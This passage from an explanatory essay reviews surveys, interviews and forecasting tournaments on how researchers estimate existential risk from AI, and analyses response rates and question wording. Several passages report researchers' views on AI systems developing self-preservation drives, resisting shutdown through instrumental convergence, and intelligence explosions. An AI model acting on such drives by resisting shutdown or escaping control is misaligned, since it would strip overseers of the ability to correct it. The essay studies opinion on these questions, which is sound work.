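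A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues produced a far larger effect. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's. If AI researchers respond like those graduates, an answer of "5%" could mean something closer to one in ten million.

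AI Impacts doubts that the answer format inflated researchers' estimates. A person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it seems unlikely that they all meant something minuscule. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably met other examples of unlikely events, gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. These points are reasonable, and the effect has been found only once so far. But nobody seems to have asked researchers the question in the other format, so it is still an open question how they would answer.

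Surveys whose questions AI Impacts did not write are a useful check on its results. A 2022 survey asked computational linguists whether it is plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% said yes. The group had no particular link to AI safety, but only about one in twenty of the target population responded, and the question did not specify a probability or mention extinction. A 2019 survey of authors at NeurIPS and ICML used the five outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. Its median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median varies, but different organisers asking different questions have all found serious concern among a large minority, and that finding is much more reliable than any particular percentage.

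### The 85% who did not answer

Only 15% of the people Grace wrote to replied. That rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the results would still overstate the field's concern if worried researchers were keener to take part. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from University College London, had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

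In one of several checks for bias, Grace's team compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the usual rate. Academics and people in industry gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on that estimate. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a higher median, 10%, so correcting for their low response rate would raise the estimate.

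Few respondents left when they saw the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Another 492 people opened it and answered nothing. The worst case for the survey's results is roughly that all of them were sceptics like Dietterich who would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Including them would then lower the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the median to just under 5%.

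The people who never opened the survey are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. Of those who responded, 58% gave a probability of at least 5%. If only 48% of those who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone would also fall below 5%. A ten-point gap is plausible, and the demographic checks could easily miss it. The exact median therefore depends heavily on who responded, but the gap would have to be much larger for only a fringe to take the risk seriously.

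The best evidence against a gap that large comes from respondents who had thought little about the issue, because they are unlikely to have signed up out of fear of AI. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, the median was 9%.

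This defends the survey at some cost to the number. If people who can barely remember considering the question give the same median as the whole sample, the 5% owes little to careful study. It shows what intelligent people who build AI say when someone asks them about a matter they have hardly looked into. The higher figure among those who had thought more might reflect better judgement, or it might mean that worried people think about the subject more. Grace and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. (Their journal article also contains a table in which 71% of those who had thought a lot give more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. That is hard to reconcile with the median of 5% that the article gives for the same question among those who had "thought more", and one of the two is probably an error.)

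Some critics distrust the funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents so that the sample is less biased. The team has released the anonymised data and the full list of questions, so outsiders can check the analysis, but they can't check who declined to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who were not taking part to say why. Only twelve did, and two of them said one reason was that they disliked the likely effects of such research, such as drawing attention away from present risks to long-term ones.

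### Answers from October 2023

The journal article came out a year ago, but respondents answered the survey in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but does not seem to have published them.

Researchers can evidently change their minds about when powerful AI will arrive without changing them about how dangerous it will be. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. It is unclear whether they became more or less worried over the same period, because the mean answer to the plain extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" on the question with five outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

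What researchers want may be changing. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The comparison is loose, because wanting frontier development to slow differs slightly from feeling hopeful about a slower world. It also doesn't show that anyone's p(doom) has risen.

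### Asking other people, or asking about other catastrophes

Who answers a survey can affect the results more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted AI Impacts' plain extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the median among the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress had passed between the surveys, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap. But the gap is unlikely to mean that the audience knew more about AI risk than the researchers did.

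In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

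The question did not mention AI, so the answers should cover all causes, including war and pandemics, although most respondents presumably had AI chiefly in mind. The sample was also far from random, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom work on reducing it and are even less likely to be invited to a summit about it. One critic of the survey complained that the guest list favoured a particular circle within the field, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The result therefore reflects the views of that circle. Even in this group, near-certainty was unusual, with nine of the 59 respondents giving 70% or more.

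When asked where the field should put its next resources, attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and strongly towards spending more on preventing people from using AI to seize power. A high probability estimate therefore also did not settle how they thought the field should respond.

In their comments, respondents disagreed about which futures count as disempowerment and whether disempowerment is bad. One put extinction below 10% and most of the risk on permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even with no humans like us around. A third excluded the case in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many of their values, which is close to what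 Sutton hopes for. A fourth wondered how much control most of us have over our own time today. Two people at this summit could therefore expect the same future but report a p(doom) of 60% and 10%, because only one of them considers that future a loss.

AI Impacts' surveys have the same weakness. AI Impacts concedes that it does not know how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction and how much was for disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. Some evidence suggests that the share for extinction is low, since several respondents wrote in other dangers and AI researchers often say they worry more about those. "Researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore a misleading summary, even though every version of the question uses extinction as its example.

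Surveys are even harder to compare when one uses a lower threshold for catastrophe. In June 2026 researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and then revise their own. The researchers set the threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, so an expert could consistently give catastrophe a high probability and extinction a probability near zero. The estimates are useful to a government preparing for large accidents or attacks, but they can't be compared directly with the 5% from AI Impacts or the 25% from the summit, because the questions were different.

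## Surveys and interviews about researchers' worries and reasons

A researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance may think about it every day, or may never have thought about it until somebody asked. Social scientists can't learn which is true, or what her reasons are, from that number alone. They also have to ask what worries her most, what she thinks AI systems are, and whether she knows the arguments that worried researchers rely on.

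### What 4,260 researchers worry about

The largest survey of this kind comes from University College London (UCL). O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran in English only, from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. It reached a wider group than AI Impacts did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

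The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. AI Impacts says the team doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure the bias that the low response rate could cause. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, since people frightened of AI and people tired of warnings about it would both have a reason to reply.

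The researchers surveyed were generally optimistic about AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought the benefits were greater than or about equal to the risks. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, 28% thought the risks were greater. More than a third of the public sample, but fewer than 1% of the researchers, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. The two groups agreed much more about harms. When choosing from a list, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

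The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people responded. After topic-modelling software proved unhelpful, researchers read the answers and sorted them into about fifty categories.

| Greatest worry (selected categories) | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
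| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that politicians and the media give it. But the figure depends on how the coders defined the category. They put someone who wrote of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, although AI Impacts' question treats permanent disempowerment and extinction as one outcome. They also left out of the 3% someone who wrote, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." Karanam, the project's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment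 of future systems.

The categories of existential risk, alignment and disempowerment add up to 8.4%, or 12% with advanced AI and unspecified safety. These totals are upper limits, because one answer could be counted in up to three categories and some answers were mild, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI," which was filed under advanced AI. Roughly 3% to 12% of respondents named losing control to AI, or something close to it, as their greatest worry. Even 12% is only about half the share who named some form of bad or careless use, which was nearly 25%.

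### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

UCL's 3% is a share of people, while the median of 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the surveys roughly agree or that one has debunked the other.

UCL's 3% figure is almost no guide to how probable a typical researcher thinks extinction is. If 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%, and three of them named it as their biggest worry while the rest named misinformation, unemployment or something else, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that 3% named existential risk. If three researchers instead put the chance at 90% and the other 97 put it at zero, UCL's result could be the same, but the median would be zero.

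People can also have good reasons to worry most about something other than the worst possible outcome. Misinformation is already here, and a researcher may have seen it hurt someone she knows and may be able to do something about it. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 5% chance still thinks it probably won't happen. Because the question allowed only one worry, the results don't distinguish a person whose second greatest fear was extinction from one who finds the idea ridiculous.

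There is still some tension between the two findings. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who multiplies probability by lives at stake will find it hard to rank fake news above extinction. A researcher who gives both answers either doesn't weigh dangers that way or doesn't quite believe her 5%. The second possibility fits AI Impacts' finding that people who had hardly thought about the matter gave the same median as everyone else.

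UCL's open question never mentions extinction, so Dietterich's complaint that a survey can plant the idea doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, it can't be used to identify people who would take the danger seriously once somebody raised it. It is a good measure of what comes to mind first, but it doesn't show that "only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction".

Researchers who name misuse as a worry may also have catastrophe in mind. In a Delphi study run by the University of Queensland and MIT, experts judged five of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if developers and governments adopt pragmatic safeguards (University of Queensland, 2026). The harms they considered included authoritarian takeover, which would not require a rogue AI.

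O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, though the survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not.

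Yet the people who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that they saw more benefits than risks overall. Expecting very powerful machines makes some researchers afraid and others impatient for them.

Among all the UCL respondents, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. Opposing top speed is a weak position, since someone content with the current pace could hold it. More than half of the researchers in the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a considerably stronger position. Opinion may have hardened in the two years between the surveys, but the difference could also be due to who answered.

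### Seeing large risks and large benefits together

Another survey exposes a weakness in the UCL question about the balance of risks and benefits. A researcher who thinks AI might cure most diseases and might also wreck democracy could reasonably answer that the risks and benefits balance. The reassuring 87% would then include both her and a colleague who thinks AI will do little good or harm.

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard distinguished these two people in an October 2025 study in the *Journal of Risk Research*. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and compared them with members of the public. Their method, latent profile analysis, groups respondents who answer many questions in similar ways, so respondents don't have to label themselves. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results as follows.

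| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The sceptical group is about as large as the 9% in the UCL survey who thought the risks outweigh the benefits, so the two surveys seem to give similar estimates of how many researchers oppose AI on balance. But the largest group of scientists, twice the size of the positive group, saw both high risks and high benefits, so many scientists are concerned about AI without opposing it. This matches AI Impacts' finding that many researchers give some probability to both wonderful and terrible outcomes. However, the study covered AI's effects on society in general, so a scientist could be ambivalent without having considered extinction.

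A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. In another 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. They were more optimistic about AI than the American public was, but both groups wanted more regulation.

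The AAAI result suggests that some researchers worry little because they doubt the dangerous kind of system will ever be built. Asking researchers about several such beliefs in one survey can show how those beliefs are related.

### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field surveyed researchers to find out which beliefs lie behind estimates as different as Yampolskiy's and LeCun's. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people he emailed had published machine learning papers at the NeurIPS conference. He also included around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he had taken part in. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked in AI safety.

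In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts and presented them with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the objections, and turned the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

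| Statement, shortened | Agree | Mean: safety researchers | Mean: academics | Mean: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
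| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who expected AIs to remain tools without goals were more likely to think that we can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "AI as uncontrollable agent" view think of future systems as more like a new species. They expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge without anyone building them in, and they want more caution.

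These are clusters of beliefs, and they do not show that researchers form two camps. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Such links could appear even if researchers were spread evenly between the two views, with many holding some beliefs from each. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have said both.

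The comparison with safety researchers rests on very few people. Their averages are all whole numbers of sevenths, which suggests seven respondents, and the industry averages are consistent with fourteen. Small differences in those columns are not meaningful. The gap on switching AIs off is large enough to be meaningful even with so few respondents, but the safety researchers came mostly from a single fellowship and may not be typical of those elsewhere.

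With that caution, the groups seem to disagree little about whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and far more about whether people could still turn such a system off and whether AGI is close enough to matter. A sceptic in this survey could accept that a machine might resist being switched off and still expect people to succeed in turning it off.

### Does ignorance lower concern, or does concern lead people to read?

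Field also asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, because those sub-goals are useful for almost any goal. For example, a system maximising a company's sales and one proving theorems would both do worse if someone switched them off, and better with more computers. Neither would need to value survival for its own sake. The idea is central to the worried side's case because it explains how a machine could become dangerous without anyone having built it to be hostile.

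According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the paper's table, which is the better source, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The other 37% must have claimed to know at least a little about it, so more than 21% had heard of it. The table also shows that 33% had no real familiarity with the alignment problem and 58% had none with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Among academics, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

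The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these concepts. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by teaching its basic ideas. His advice depends on unfamiliarity causing the lack of concern, but the same correlation would appear if it didn't. People who already fear AI will read about its dangers and learn the concepts. If someone thinks AGI is a century away, they have little reason to read about controlling it, so that belief could explain both their unfamiliarity and their lack of concern. Field's sampling adds to the problem, because he recruited most of his safety researchers through a programme for people who study these ideas.

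People who know a field's terms are more likely to believe its claims, whether or not the field is sound. People who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely to trust horoscopes, just as people who can explain what a retrovirus is are more likely to think that viruses cause disease. Judging whether a field's claims deserve belief therefore requires examining the arguments for them.

Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Most of them do roughly this at work. Something similar probably happened with instrumental convergence. About half the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is close to what the theory predicts, but only 37% said they knew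 even a little about the theory. At least 14% therefore seem to have accepted its conclusion while knowing no more than its name.

Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. A sceptic who accused them of fearing AI because they don't know how it works would be making as weak an inference as the first.

An experiment could separate cause from effect, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts and asked for their views before and after. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. The experiment can't settle the question, because fewer than 30 of the 111 respondents read each text,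 and reading one passage is very different from spending months with a literature. In a stronger test, informed people on both sides would study each other's arguments at length. Organisers of structured debates between sceptics and people worried about AI have tried to do this.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains part of the disagreement. A researcher who agrees that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and has never heard a counterargument, might well change her answer after hearing one. But LeCun has debated these arguments in public for years and rejects them, so unfamiliarity can't explain everyone's view.

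### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can reveal reasoning that a scale from 1 to 5 leaves out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They discussed the automation of AI research and the possibility that it leads to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build increasingly better AI systems until the process no longer requires people.

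Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this result can't be generalized to the field. The team invited 182 people, and found many of them through workshops on related topics or by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". People who write about self-improving AI are more likely than others to think it matters. Another ten participants came through personal networks and recommendations. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students.

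The interviews are more useful for showing the steps in the participants' reasoning. Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. One participant argued that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine learning research. A professor expected companies to remove people from the process once people became the bottleneck. Almost everyone was willing to treat an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automation, but they disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would happen.

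Their leading fears were that a few companies or governments would gain too much power, and that progress would accelerate where outsiders couldn't see it. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the most capable research systems for themselves. But the body of the paper, which relies on Claude to classify the transcripts, reports that only 20 people gave a clear answer. Half of them expected internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. These worries differ from the fear of a rogue machine because they would remain even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly.

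The reasons participants gave for secrecy were mostly commercial. In 12 interviews they mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and in ten they mentioned that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. As a reason against secrecy, ten participants said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Fewer seem to have foreseen that safety would be a reason for secrecy. In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had come to think their strongest internal models were too unsafe to release.

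Participants agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. They were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them, but nearly all favoured measures to make companies more open. Some explained why a particular remedy might be worse than the problem.

Field and colleagues also found a divide between researchers at the leading companies and academics, who were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers may know more because they work with systems outsiders haven't seen. They may also have joined those companies because they already believed in rapid progress. Interviews with 11 current or former company employees and nine academics can't distinguish between these explanations.

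*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of an October 2026 event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests a third explanation, that academics learned from the "AI winters" to avoid speculation. Those periods followed promises by earlier researchers of far more than they could deliver, and the field came to value rigorous results over predictions. If this is right, an academic's silence about superintelligence partly reflects professional norms, and counting it as disbelief in a survey would be a mistake.

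That caution has had less support lately because, according to the same account, it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers feel sure AI won't manage soon. AI systems were much weaker when Field's respondents called AGI too distant to worry about and AAAI's doubted that current methods would lead to it, so neither result is a safe guide to opinion at the end of 2026. Concern about automated research has meanwhile spread well beyond a couple of dozen interviewees, and *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatures from company employees. Yet some of the researchers in the academic's account show little worry about their own dramatic forecasts. When asked, they say that AI will surely surpass us at every cognitive task soon enough, but they otherwise "seem to live their lives as before".

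## Forecasting tournaments and panels on AI

A researcher can fill in a survey in fifteen minutes, with no penalty for a careless estimate and no need to defend it. In a forecasting tournament, participants write down their reasons, argue with people who disagree, revise their estimates and can earn money for accuracy. If researchers' estimates of AI risk differ because they answer in haste or have never heard the opposing arguments, a tournament should bring those estimates closer together.

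The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has run the main tests of this idea. Tetlock, who had earlier found that political experts forecast poorly, co-authored its largest studies.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Eighty of them were superforecasters, who had been outstandingly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within about two years. The other 89 were experts, some on a particular danger and some on existential risk in general.

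Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers put superforecasters and experts together, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts.

The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, but questions about 2100 would resolve too late for that. For long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted best scored highest. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

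The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (July 2023) gives the main results. In the table, catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
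| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement seems to come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

The tournament's figure for extinction, 0.38%, is low partly because it would be hard to kill almost everyone. Several teams argued that even a hostile system would have little reason to hunt people down on small islands or in remote villages. That is a fair point about extinction, but it doesn't apply to permanent disempowerment, which the tournament didn't ask about. The 0.38% therefore covers fewer outcomes than a p(doom) does.

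Superforecasters might also have given low numbers because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive this century. A questionnaire after the tournament tested this by asking for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% for extinction from AI to 1% on that assumption, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what happens once AGI exists.

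The two groups nevertheless both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Four months of argument

Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, since each side should then have learned something from the other's beliefs. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they will never be embarrassed by the result. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else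 was.

That pattern fits their explanation, but we would also expect it from someone who sincerely thinks AI will be safe until it surpasses us and deadly afterwards. Such a person has no reason to make extreme forecasts for 2024. The superforecasters were just as hard to persuade, so if stubbornness is the explanation, it applies to both sides.

The format may have been part of the reason. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalls working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. Another wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. A third commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, while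 only 9% of the superforecasters had. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI.

Reciprocal scoring measures how well participants predict other people's forecasts. Those who did best gave lower estimates of every risk, but a participant can predict a group's opinions well and still share its mistakes. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

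### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with these answers. AI had improved much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

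| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These are presumably the probabilities that forecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only about 50% on that measure, because results should beat her median estimate half the time. The experts were still well below 50%, and the superforecasters were much lower than the experts. However, all four results came from the same burst of progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

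Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

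Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have scored at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

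### Why a good record does not vouch for a p(doom)

Using these results to choose between 3% and 0.38% requires assuming that people who forecast well over a few years lean towards a particular view of the next eighty years. A sceptic relies on this assumption to argue that superforecasters' low number deserves more trust because they have the best records. A worried expert also relies on it to reply that the higher number deserves more trust because superforecasters misjudged AI more badly than anyone.

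The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Suppose one participant gives extinction from AI a probability of 0.1%, another gives it 10%, and both have excellent records on hydrogen prices and test scores. At most one of these estimates can be right, but both come from people with excellent records, so trusting people with good records doesn't help in choosing a p(doom).

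Forecasting skill may still help with long-term questions. With only 38 questions and participants who scored so much alike, luck could hide a real link between accuracy and opinion. But anyone who cites a forecasting record in support of a p(doom) assumes this link exists, and the tournament provides no evidence of it. Even a strong link might not hold for an unprecedented event, because the habit of expecting the world to go on much as before could mislead forecasters.

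There is weak evidence that some excellent forecasters are more worried than the average superforecaster. A commenter on the tournament's announcement points out that Samotsvety and Metaculus, two forecasting groups with very strong results in another contest, estimate a higher chance of AI catastrophe. The commenter warns that these examples are few and that the groups have social ties to people who worry about AI.

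Experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are more relevant than forecasts of hydrogen prices. But they concern how fast AI improves, and most of the tournament's disagreement remained when participants assumed AGI would arrive.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In its next project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be resolved early and whose answers would distinguish the two views. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in April and May 2023 by 22 people whom the organisers picked because they disagreed. Nine superforecasters and two domain experts formed the sceptical group, and eleven domain experts formed the concerned group. The organisers found the concerned experts through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

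This format avoided several faults of the tournament. Participants concentrated on AI, talked on video calls and spent between 25 and 100 hours each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Matthews (2024) explained in *Vox* that this meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below 1% of its present size, for at least a million years. A comfortable life under permanent AI control would not count as a catastrophe.

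| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

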